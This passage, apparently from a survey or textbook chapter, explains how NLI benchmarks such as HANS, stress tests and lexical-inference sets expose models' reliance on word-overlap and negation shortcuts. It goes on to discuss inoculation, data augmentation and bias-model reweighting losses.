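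### Three nested heuristics

HANS targets three shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics:

- The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words, in any order.
- The subsequence heuristic assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails any phrase or clause that forms a complete unit in its grammatical structure.

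| Heuristic | Cue-consistent pair (entailment) | Cue-breaking pair (non-entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. / The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. / Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. |
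| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. / The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. |

"The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run of words in the sentence about the senator, but it isn't a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs to the phrase "near the lawyer". Every constituent is an unbroken run, and every unbroken run consists of words from the premise, so the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic predicts "entailment" on all of HANS, whereas the constituent heuristic causes errors only on the constituent items.

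All three heuristics work well on MNLI's training set. The broader counts in this table include the narrower ones:

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Heuristic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The 261 pairs on which the lexical overlap heuristic fails make up less than 0.1% of the 392,702 training pairs, so ordinary training rarely penalizes a model for using it. In about half of them (133), the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, such as "I don't care" with "I care". A model could learn to predict "contradiction" for those pairs and keep the heuristic for everything else.

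In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) count 727 non-entailed pairs with complete overlap in MNLI. Their count may be higher because they matched words by a different rule, but 727 pairs is still under 0.2% of the training set.

In SNLI, high word overlap is better evidence against contradiction than for entailment. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, found that of the 1,000 pairs with the largest share of words in common, 51% were entailments, 41% neutral and 8.5% contradictions.

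### How the items were made

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five with the label entailment and five with non-entailment, and a program generated 1,000 items from each. One template for the subsequence heuristic is

The N₁ P the N₂ V. / The N₂ V.

In the template, N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling it in gives the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran", which the premise does not entail. To keep the three groups separate, no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and none in the subsequence group is a constituent of the premise.

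HANS has two controls to rule out other explanations. The first is a vocabulary made up mostly of people, such as doctors, senators and tourists, who can plausibly do any of the actions to one another. If the set instead paired the premise "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis because books don't read.

As a second control, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction that the test item requires. For example, to recognize that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a model must have learned that a clause can follow "believed".

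HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the choice between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since the actor may have helped the judge as well. It could also be a contradiction, since a reader would normally assume that the actor did not. A model trained on MNLI still predicts one of three labels, so scoring uses the label with the highest probability and counts both neutral and contradiction as "non-entailment".

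Adding the probabilities of neutral and contradiction first would sometimes give a different answer from taking the most probable label. With 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction, the most probable label is "entailment", but adding gives "non-entailment" a probability of 0.60. McCoy and colleagues found little difference in practice, because the models nearly always assigned more than half of the probability to a single label.

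### Scoring by label and heuristic

The average over all of HANS can hide complete failure, as three simple rules show:

| Rule | Entailed items | Non-entailed items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guess among three labels, then merge two | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Answer "non-entailment" on a random 40% of items | 60% | 40% | 50% |

None of these rules uses the relation between the sentences. The third is especially relevant to debiasing methods. If a method makes a model that always answered "entailment" switch to "neutral" at random on 40% of items, the model's score on non-entailed items rises from 0% to 40%. This looks like progress unless one also sees that its score on entailed items falls from 100% to 60%. An average above 50% is ambiguous too, since 75% could mean 75% on both labels or 100% on one and 50% on the other.

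The two label scores can be recovered if a paper gives the average *A* and the share *S* of items on which the model answered "entailment". Because the labels are balanced,

accuracy on entailed items = *A* + *S* − ½,

accuracy on non-entailed items = *A* − *S* + ½.

Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* that BERT with ordinary training on MNLI averaged 52% accuracy on HANS and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the items. Its accuracy was therefore about 97% on the entailed items and 7% on the others.

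Min, Yang and Wein also prompted GPT-4o without fine-tuning, and it averaged 82%. When they added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the average rose to 87%, and GPT-4o gave 1,759 more negative answers. By the same formulas, it gained about 11 points on non-entailed items and lost about one on entailed ones, so nearly all the extra negative answers were correct. On MNLI, however, the graphs lowered its accuracy from 91% to 75%. They conclude that the graphs exaggerate surface differences between the sentences and don't help the model reason about meaning. A higher HANS score, even one split by label, should be read alongside the score on ordinary items.

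Splitting results by heuristic also matters, because a model may still rely on the shortcut for only some structures. A full report has six numbers, one for each combination of the two labels and three heuristics. This breakdown is still useful for BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT after ordinary training averages 52.4% on HANS but only 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items.

### What the models of 2019 did

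McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM processes each sentence in order, SPINN uses a parse tree, and BERT was among the strongest models at the time. In the table, "overlap", "run" and "constituent" label the three groups of items.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap / run / constituent | Non-entailed: overlap / run / constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
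| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% / 100% / 97% | 1% / 2% / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 100% / 99% | 1% / 2% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 96% / 93% | 2% / 6% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 99% / 98% | 16% / 4% / 16% |

The difference in accuracy between the two labels is better evidence of a shortcut than low average accuracy would be. HANS sentences are about equally unfamiliar under both labels, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain scores near 100% on one label and near zero on the other.

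A model could, however, tend to predict "entailment" whenever it is unsure. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, randomly corrupted the spelling of MNLI pairs on which BERT had been unsure during training. BERT's accuracy rose by 18 to 36 points on the entailed pairs and fell by 10 to 29 points on the contradictions. Bhargava et al. suspect that BERT relied on whatever word overlap remained. If so, its tendency to predict "entailment" comes from the same shortcut, though the experiment doesn't rule out a general preference for "entailment" under uncertainty.

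BERT's accuracy also varied widely between templates. It scored 0% on swaps of subject and object and 39% on non-entailed conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists". The 39% partly reflects a tendency to answer "non-entailment" on any conjunction. BERT also gave that answer on 23% of the entailed conjunctions, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" with "The secretaries saw the actors", so it distinguished the two kinds only slightly. Its 77% accuracy on the entailed conjunctions was its lowest on any entailed template.

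BERT did worse on unbroken runs than on constituents, even though the constituent heuristic is narrower. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence templates they chose may be harder, or that BERT follows a broad heuristic but makes exceptions for certain constituents. Another possible reason is that MNLI has few counterexamples with unbroken runs that aren't constituents. Subtracting the narrower counts from the broader ones leaves 189 contradicting pairs with overlap only, 14 with an unbroken run that isn't a constituent, and 58 with a constituent. BERT scored lowest on the group with the fewest counterexamples, but three groups are too few to establish a pattern.

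Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, averaging 76% on HANS compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. McCoy and colleagues calculated the HANS average after excluding 105 of 200 participants for missing at least one easy control question. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97% on HANS.

Some templates are known to mislead readers. In an earlier experiment, people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some of them said that Jerry had played the violin. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed items (77%), so they probably weren't relying on overlap. Their overall accuracy of 76% means that HANS's labels match a linguist's reading more closely than a hurried reader's, and a model that copied the typical crowd worker would not score 100%.

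### Training on similar items

Because MNLI has so few counterexamples, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new items from the same 30 templates, added them to MNLI's training set (an increase of about 8%), and retrained all four models. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, ESIM at least 99%, and SPINN at least 90%. Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on the non-entailed overlap items, many of which a model cannot classify correctly without using word order.

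BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same (84.1% before, 84.4% after), and so did ESIM's. Decomposable Attention lost six points, and SPINN lost three.

A model could reach 100% by memorising which label goes with which template. To check for this, the researchers repeated the training five times, leaving out a different six templates each time, and tested the models on those six. BERT's results were uneven:

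| Template left out of training | Correct label | MNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors." / "The artists saw the authors." | non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager." / "The lawyers advised the manager." | entailment | 100% | 96% |
| "Because the banker ran, …" / "The banker ran." | entailment | 100% | 3% |
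| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." / "The presidents saw the tourists." | non-entailment | 39% | 8% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists." / "The tourists supported the authors." | entailment | 100% | 0% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | non-entailment | 0% | 0% |

The adverb results are the best evidence of real transfer. BERT handled both adverb templates well, even though neither was in the added data and the two differ only in the adverb. The passive results show the clearest failure. Each time the researchers left out one passive template, the other stayed in the training data with the opposite label, and BERT gave that label to every passive it was tested on. It had apparently learned to associate that label with passive premises, regardless of who did what to whom.

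BERT had learned from other templates that a clause inside a sentence may not be true, and it overapplied this to clauses after "because", labeling nearly all of the true ones as not entailed.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on pairs of comparisons generated by Dasgupta and colleagues, such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". HANS contains no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. Training on the added HANS-like items raised BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%. Accuracy on the entailed comparisons stayed at 100%, so BERT wasn't just answering "non-entailment" more often. The researchers suspect that accuracy on the long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

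Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, found similar limits with other kinds of inference. They warn that a model that improves after training on a challenge set may have learned the set's distribution rather than the phenomenon. In their tests, BERT had trouble generalizing from sentences like "I baked him a cake" to more complex syntax, and it failed to apply comparisons such as "more than 4" across different ranges of numbers. A high HANS score after training on HANS's own templates is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles word order in general. Scores on templates and datasets the model never saw are more informative.

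### Data or architecture

The augmentation results show that ESIM and BERT can represent the distinctions in HANS, so the training data must account for much of their failure. BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects also suggests this, because earlier work had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Training on MNLI evidently did little to make BERT use that ability. Architecture matters too, because SPINN learned from the same MNLI pairs as ESIM and did somewhat better on non-entailed examples whose hypothesis was a run of words or a constituent from the premise.

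In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested two explanations for BERT's failure. BERT may not encode the necessary syntactic information, in which case it would need many training examples of each construction. Or it may encode the information but not use it for the task, in which case a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

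They took MNLI hypotheses, swapped subject and object, and added the results to the training set. With 405 added examples, about 0.1% of the training data, BERT got every subject-object swap in HANS right. With 1,215, its accuracy on all non-entailed overlap items rose from 28% to 73%, and its MNLI accuracy didn't change. (The 28% comes from 100 training runs. McCoy and colleagues' 16% comes from a single model, and *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) documents how much such runs differ.)

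The improvement extended to constructions that weren't in the added examples. On pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", accuracy rose from 41% to 89%. Adding sentences with randomly shuffled words and random labels had no such effect, so BERT needed examples that showed how word order changes the label. These results support the idea that BERT has the relevant syntactic knowledge but doesn't connect it to the inference task. But accuracy on passives remained at 13%, and BERT may lack the knowledge needed there. The added examples also lowered accuracy on items where the overlapping hypothesis does follow from the premise.

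Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from MNLI, starting with the non-entailed pairs that had the most word overlap. As they removed more, the HANS scores of most pretrained models fell to near chance, while removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. Pretraining thus seems to help a model learn from a few counterexamples, but the model still needs them.

How much a model learns from those few examples depends on the model. Bhargava and colleagues trained several models on the same MNLI data and measured average HANS scores of 50% for a very small BERT, 54% for the standard one, 72% for the large one and 80% for the large RoBERTa. Longer training also helps. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for 20 passes through the data, its MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. A debiasing method that trains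 for longer could therefore raise the HANS score even if its debiasing step had no effect.

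## Stress tests and what failing them shows

HANS tests one family of shortcuts with sentences written for the purpose. Naik and colleagues instead looked at what a strong model got wrong on MNLI and wrote rules that alter existing sentences to provoke the same kinds of error. They called the resulting test sets stress tests. A low score on one can mean that the training data don't cover the skill it tests, that the model can't learn that skill, or that the test itself is faulty.

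### From an error analysis to six tests

Naik and colleagues read 100 of the model's mistakes from each half of MNLI's development data. In the matched half, they attributed 29% to word overlap, where the model predicted "entailment" because the sentences shared many words or "neutral" because they shared few. They attributed 13% to negation words, 12% to missing world knowledge, and between 3% and 5% each to antonyms, numbers, long premises and bad grammar. Another 6% were unclear even to people, and 26% had no visible cause.

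The last two groups and world knowledge have no tests, so the six tests correspond to 57% of the mistakes. Two are competence tests, which require an inference about antonyms or numbers. Three are distraction tests, which add words that shouldn't matter. The last is a noise test, which misspells one word.

| Test | Example | Labels confirmed by checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | The Joint Venture had justified itself by failure. / … by success. | 86% |
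| Numbers | "Adam spent 1/6 of his lifetime in adolescence" / the same sentence with "less than" before the fraction | 91% |
| Overlap | Hypothesis + "and true is true" | 91% |
| Negation | Hypothesis + "and false is not true" | no figure given |
| Length | Premise + "and true is true", five times | 85% |
| Spelling | Then he ran. / He ran like an athleet. | no figure given |

All 3,295 antonym pairs are labeled contradiction. A program created them by replacing a noun or adjective with an antonym from WordNet, a database of word meanings. But replacing "yes" with "no" at the end of a conversational sentence, for example, doesn't necessarily contradict it. If the checkers' sample was typical, a careful reader would lose up to 14 points on this test. The 7,596 number pairs come from sentences in algebra problems, and the checkers considered 98% of a sample trivial for people.

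### Why a tautology leaves the label unchanged

The distraction tests depend on a simple argument from logic. A tautology is a statement that is true in every possible situation, such as "true is true". If T is a tautology, then "h and T" is true exactly when h is true. So if a premise p entails h, it also entails "h and T", and "p and T" entails h. The same reasoning covers contradiction and neutral, so every altered pair keeps its old label and nobody has to relabel anything. For a tautology *a*, the score is

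Adv(*a*) = (1/|D|) Σ 1{f(pᵢ, hᵢ, *a*) = cᵢ}.

D is the set of original pairs, cᵢ is the label of pair *i*, and f gives the model's answer when *a* is attached to one of the sentences. The bracketed term is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if not, so the formula gives ordinary accuracy on the altered pairs.

Readers don't always follow logic, though, because they expect each part of a sentence to be there for a reason. In MNLI, a hypothesis that adds something to the premise is also often neutral. The checkers' agreement rates of 91% and 85% suggest that most people disregard the odd wording, and Naik and colleagues describe these rates as similar to those for MNLI itself.

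The overlap test works in the opposite direction from HANS, because the added words lower the overlap. If a premise contains all six words of a hypothesis, adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis reduces the share of its words found in the premise from six in six to six in ten. The overlap cue is now misleading for the entailed items, which a model that relies on overlap should call neutral. A debiasing method that only makes a model less likely to answer "entailment" could therefore improve its score on HANS's non-entailed items and worsen its score on the overlap test.

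### What the models got wrong

Naik and colleagues tested six models from around 2017, each of which turns the two sentences into vectors separately. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) repeated the tests with the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a similar pretrained model. The table gives accuracy on the matched half of the data for these three models and three of the older ones. The BiLSTMs are networks that read a sentence in both directions.

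| Model | MNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 63.5% | 6.3% | 30.3% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Simple BiLSTM | 70.2% | 13.2% | 31.3% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2% | 15.1% | 21.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 64.6% | 56.8% | 61.2% | 57.3% | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
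| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 85.3% |

The stacked BiLSTM had the highest MNLI score of the six older models and the lowest score on four of the stress tests. It was also the model whose mistakes Naik and colleagues had analysed. As with ANLI, items designed around one model's errors may be especially hard for that model.

On the antonym test, the older models mostly predicted "entailment", presumably because the two sentences differ in a single word. They did better on antonyms that appeared in the training data. Of the antonym pairs that both the best and the worst model got right, 90% occurred in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57% of the pairs that both got wrong.

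The negation test doesn't show that models have learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. If they had, they should have called more pairs contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase. The models answered "neutral" too often, as they did on the overlap test. Most of the loss in accuracy also occurs without negation. For all nine models in the two studies, adding "and false is not true" lowers it by only 3 to 11 points more than adding "and true is true". "Not" is also a fairly weak cue for contradiction in MNLI. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reports that only 45.3% of the training pairs with "not" are contradictions, compared with more than half of those with "no", "never", "any" or "anything".

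Low overlap doesn't fully explain the losses either. Aspillaga and colleagues attached "and true is true" to the hypothesis between one and five times. Each repetition makes the hypothesis less like the premise, yet XLNet lost about 20 points with one copy and recovered almost completely with five. The direction of the errors also varied between models, even though BERT's and RoBERTa's scores on the overlap test were only three points apart. BERT and XLNet mostly called entailed pairs neutral, as a model relying on overlap would, but RoBERTa mostly called neutral pairs entailed.

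### The same cues in natural sentences

Zhou and Bansal looked for these cues in unaltered sentences, using two sets of 1,100 MNLI pairs each. For the first, they chose pairs with "not", "no", "never", "any" or "anything" in the hypothesis and no negation in the premise, and balanced the set so that half are contradictions. Cue-breaking pairs are scarce, so they moved some out of the training set. For the second, they ranked pairs by the share of words the two sentences have in common and took the top 550 entailed and top 550 non-entailed pairs.

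They then gave BERT ordinary training on MNLI, with and without extra pairs that had tautologies attached. For the contradiction words, they extended Naik's negation test with phrases such as "and false is never true". The table shows accuracy on the cue-breaking items only, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Overlap, natural | Overlap, tautology | Contradiction words, natural | Contradiction words, tautology |
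|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.0% | 6.5% | 71.2% | 41.9% |
| MNLI + 500 altered pairs | 87.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| MNLI + 50,000 altered pairs | 87.5% | 83.8% | 71.5% | 83.0% |

After training on 500 altered pairs, BERT handles the tautologies almost as well as ordinary MNLI items. But its accuracy on the natural pairs barely changes, so it learned only about the added phrases from the extra training.

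Overlap looks far worse than contradiction words in the tautology scores, but not on the natural sets. Labels in the natural sets are balanced, so BERT's overall accuracy of 90.5% for overlap implies about 94% on the entailed pairs, seven points higher than on the non-entailed ones. The same calculation for contradiction words gives about 97% on contradictions, 26 points higher than on the other pairs. BERT therefore seems to rely more on contradiction words than on overlap in ordinary MNLI sentences.

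Zhou and Bansal interpret the 6.5% as a sign that BERT still has a strong overlap bias despite its 87% on the natural set. BERT's low scores on HANS support them to some extent, since many of the non-entailed pairs with high overlap in the natural set can be identified by a negation. But the 6.5% is poor evidence of an overlap bias, because a small amount of training removes the failure and changes little elsewhere.

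### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this kind of retraining into a way to find out why a model fails. They train a model on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on the original test set and the challenge set. They then continue training on a few items from the challenge set, stopping when accuracy on the original development data no longer improves, and measure both scores again. They distinguish three outcomes, and all three occurred when they applied the method to ESIM:

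| Result of the extra training | Likely reason for the original failure | Stress tests on which ESIM showed it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes and original accuracy holds | The original training data lack such items | overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | The model can't adapt to such items | spelling, length |
| Original accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, for instance because one has a cue that the other lacks | numbers |

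On the overlap and negation tests, 100 items (less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set) closed more than 90% of ESIM's gap. Liu and colleagues conclude that these tests are hard because MNLI lacks examples that are easy to add, not because the model can't capture the meaning.

Extra training hardly helped on the spelling test, even when ESIM had access to the individual letters of each word, so unfamiliar word forms can't be the whole problem. The length result is less informative because ESIM was only 2.5 points below its original accuracy before the extra training and had little to recover.

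The number test turned out to have a flaw. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 items, which is far too few to learn arithmetic from. Liu and colleagues found that three rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" label 82% of the test correctly:

| Where the phrase occurs | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | contradiction | 1,235 of 1,235 |
| In the hypothesis | neutral | 2,532 of 2,664 |
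| Only in the premise | entailment | 2,466 of 3,697 |

None of the rules depends on a number. The pattern follows from how Naik and colleagues made the items. They created entailed pairs by adding one of these phrases to the hypothesis, and neutral pairs by swapping the two sentences of an entailed pair. By that description, the phrase should appear in the hypothesis of entailed pairs and the premise of neutral ones, but Liu and colleagues counted the opposite. One of the two papers probably has premise and hypothesis reversed, but rules of this kind work either way.

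A high score on the number test after such training is therefore not evidence of numerical reasoning. Low scores before that training are still informative, because a model trained only on MNLI has had no chance to learn these rules. The antonym test has a simpler version of the same problem, since its label is always contradiction and a model could get a perfect score by giving that answer every time. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main analysis for this reason.

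Their method can't always distinguish missing training data from a flawed test, because retraining can close the performance gap in either case. It helps to also test the retrained model on items made differently. Naik and colleagues had done this on a small scale, retraining models with an added copy of every training pair that included the phrase "and false is not true". The simple BiLSTM's accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its normal accuracy. It scored only 49.0% when the test used "green is not red" instead, which showed that it had learned to ignore one phrase.

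Rozen and colleagues ran a similar test with numbers. They trained BERT on comparisons between numbers from 30 to 49, then tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, using the same sentence templates. Even after 20,000 training items, its accuracy on the new ranges stayed below 70%. It did much better on the original range, and they suspect that it had memorised which number in a pair is larger. They conclude that BERT itself has a weakness. If they had tested only numbers from the training range, they would have blamed MNLI for lacking such items.

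A score that stays the same after inoculation is not conclusive either, because it comes from one architecture, trained in one way on at most 1,000 items. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa lose only five to seven points on the spelling test without any inoculation, so the weakness that Liu and colleagues found in ESIM is not common to all neural networks.

### Changing one word

A model may also fail because it hasn't learned what the words mean. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) tests for this by replacing one word or short phrase in premises from SNLI's training set to make hypotheses. "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar", on SNLI's assumption that both describe the same event. "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy". Every replacement word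 occurs in SNLI's training data. Three crowd workers checked each pair, and Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

ESIM scored 87.9% on SNLI's test set and 65.6% on the new set, and Decomposable Attention fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. On the new set, a version of ESIM with access to WordNet scored 83.5%, and a program that only looked up the two words in WordNet scored 85.8%. But 7,164 of the set's 8,193 pairs are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than any of these systems scored on it. Glockner and colleagues warn that the set is too skewed for training or for use as a main test.

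The breakdown by word pair is more useful. For each pair of swapped words, they counted how often SNLI's training contradictions have one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis:

| Occurrences in training | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

ESIM recognised 96% of the contradictions between colours, which are common in photo captions, but only 3% of those between planets. This is good evidence of a gap in the training data, since the same model handles the same kind of inference well once it has seen the words contrasted a few times. ESIM's 99.7% on synonyms is weak evidence that it knows word meanings, because the two sentences in each pair are nearly identical and a model that relied on overlap would also get them right.

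Pretraining has since closed the gap on Glockner's set. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and the best score on the set was 97.9%. Models of various types and sizes did well, so the set no longer distinguishes well between them. On Naik's stress tests, the best score was 76.8% on the hardest part, 14.4 points below the same model's ordinary accuracy, and 90.6% on the easiest, 0.9 points below. These are the best results from many models, so a typical model would score lower.

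### Tautologies in prompts

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested prompted language models by adding phrases with negation words to the hypotheses of 3,000 MNLI pairs. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. It scored 58.3% on the altered pairs when asked to reason step by step, and 67.3% when also given worked examples. A small Llama 2 model lost no accuracy, but it started at only 54%.

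Two of the six phrases may not be tautologies: "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change". A reader who doubts that history never changes should relabel an entailment pair as "neutral" once the phrase is added. This can't account for all of GPT-4's 31-point drop. Only entailment pairs would change label, and if they make up a third of the items and each phrase appears in a sixth, the two phrases would change the labels of about 11% of the test.

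A model that passed this test would have learned to disregard a "not" that makes no difference, but it might still misunderstand one that changes the meaning. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, often repeat their answer when a prompt is negated, changing it only 29% to 63% of the time. Other perturbation tests remove words that do matter, and a high score on these is suspicious. For example, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) remove all the nouns in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*.

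### Slang, emoji and filler words

People write informally more often than they write phrases like "and true is true". In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) altered SNLI and MNLI in three ways: replacing words with slang ("friend" becomes "homie"), replacing nouns and verbs with emoji, and adding a filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the end of the hypothesis. The table shows accuracy on SNLI for the small encoder ELECTRA, the large version of RoBERTa and a prompted GPT-4o-mini, followed by ELECTRA with two remedies.

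| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 89.1% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 89.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.9% | 87.3% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 81.6% |
| ELECTRA, text converted back | 89.1% | 88.9% | 88.7% | 82.4% | 84.4% |
| ELECTRA, informal training data | 89.4% | 89.1% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 84.5% |
| ELECTRA, both remedies | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

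Emoji and fillers reduce ELECTRA's accuracy by about the same amount, but for different reasons. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into units the model can process, has no entry for most emoji and replaces them with a single "unknown" symbol. Because this discards the information before it reaches the model, training on more emoji helps only partly, while converting them back to words before tokenization restores nearly all the accuracy. RoBERTa's tokenizer can represent any emoji, but it breaks them into fragments, and RoBERTa also loses eight points.

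Fillers reach the model intact, but ELECTRA hasn't seen them in NLI data and tends to treat them as a sign of contradiction, which it predicted for 14% of the entailed pairs and 17% of the neutral ones. Both failures occur on unfamiliar input and don't involve cues that the workers left in SNLI's hypotheses, so there is no obvious reason to expect a debiasing method aimed at dataset cues to fix them.

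The fillers also help to interpret the tautology tests, because both add words that are irrelevant to the inference. On MNLI, a filler lowered RoBERTa's score by 3 points, whereas "and true is true" lowered it by about 26 in Aspillaga and colleagues' experiment. Extra words alone evidently don't explain the larger drop. It may occur because the tautology is a whole clause that makes a claim.

Aluguvelly reports no human check of the labels. The emoji are the main worry, because "man", "boy" and "guy" can all become the same symbol, which would erase the difference between two sentences that differed only in those words. The damage is probably small, since converting the emoji back returns ELECTRA's accuracy to within half a point of its score on the original text, even though it recovers the exact original word only 73% of the time.

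Aluguvelly argues that training on informal text teaches a model to ignore fillers in general, whereas a deletion list covers only the words on it. The experiment doesn't test this claim, because the training and test items draw from the same nine fillers. The simple BiLSTM also looked robust until Naik and colleagues changed the tautology.

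## How debiasing methods change training

Debiasing methods try to take away the reward that ordinary training gives to shortcuts. They differ in how much someone has to know about the cue beforehand:

| What the researcher must know | Methods |
|---|---|
| The cue, well enough to build a bias model or a list of features | example reweighting, debiased focal loss, product of experts, residual fitting, learned-mixin, confidence regularisation, adversarial removal, linear erasure, invariant risk minimisation (as tried on NLI), filtered and counterfactual data |
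| The group that each item belongs to | group DRO, balanced sampling, last-layer retraining |
| Only that some cue exists | shallow or small bias models, Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice |

### Weighting items by a bias model

Many of these methods use a bias model, a weak classifier that can learn the cue and little else. For cues in the hypothesis, the bias model takes only the hypothesis as input. For word overlap, *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) trains a small network on hand-picked features, such as which words the sentences share, how much their lengths differ and whether "not" occurs. The bias model affects how the main model trains, but only the main model makes predictions at test time.

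Let b_k be the probability that the bias model gives to label *k*, p_k the main model's probability, and *y* the correct label. The simplest method is example reweighting, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use as a baseline:

L = −(1 − b_y) log p_y.

An item that the bias model gets right with 90% confidence keeps a tenth of its weight. Debiased focal loss, from Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, raises the weight to a power γ:

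L = −(1 − b_y)^γ log p_y.

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set it to 2, which cuts the same item's weight to a hundredth of its original value.

A product of experts instead multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and applies the loss to the result:

p̂_k = b_k p_k / Σ_j b_j p_j,  L = −log p̂_y.

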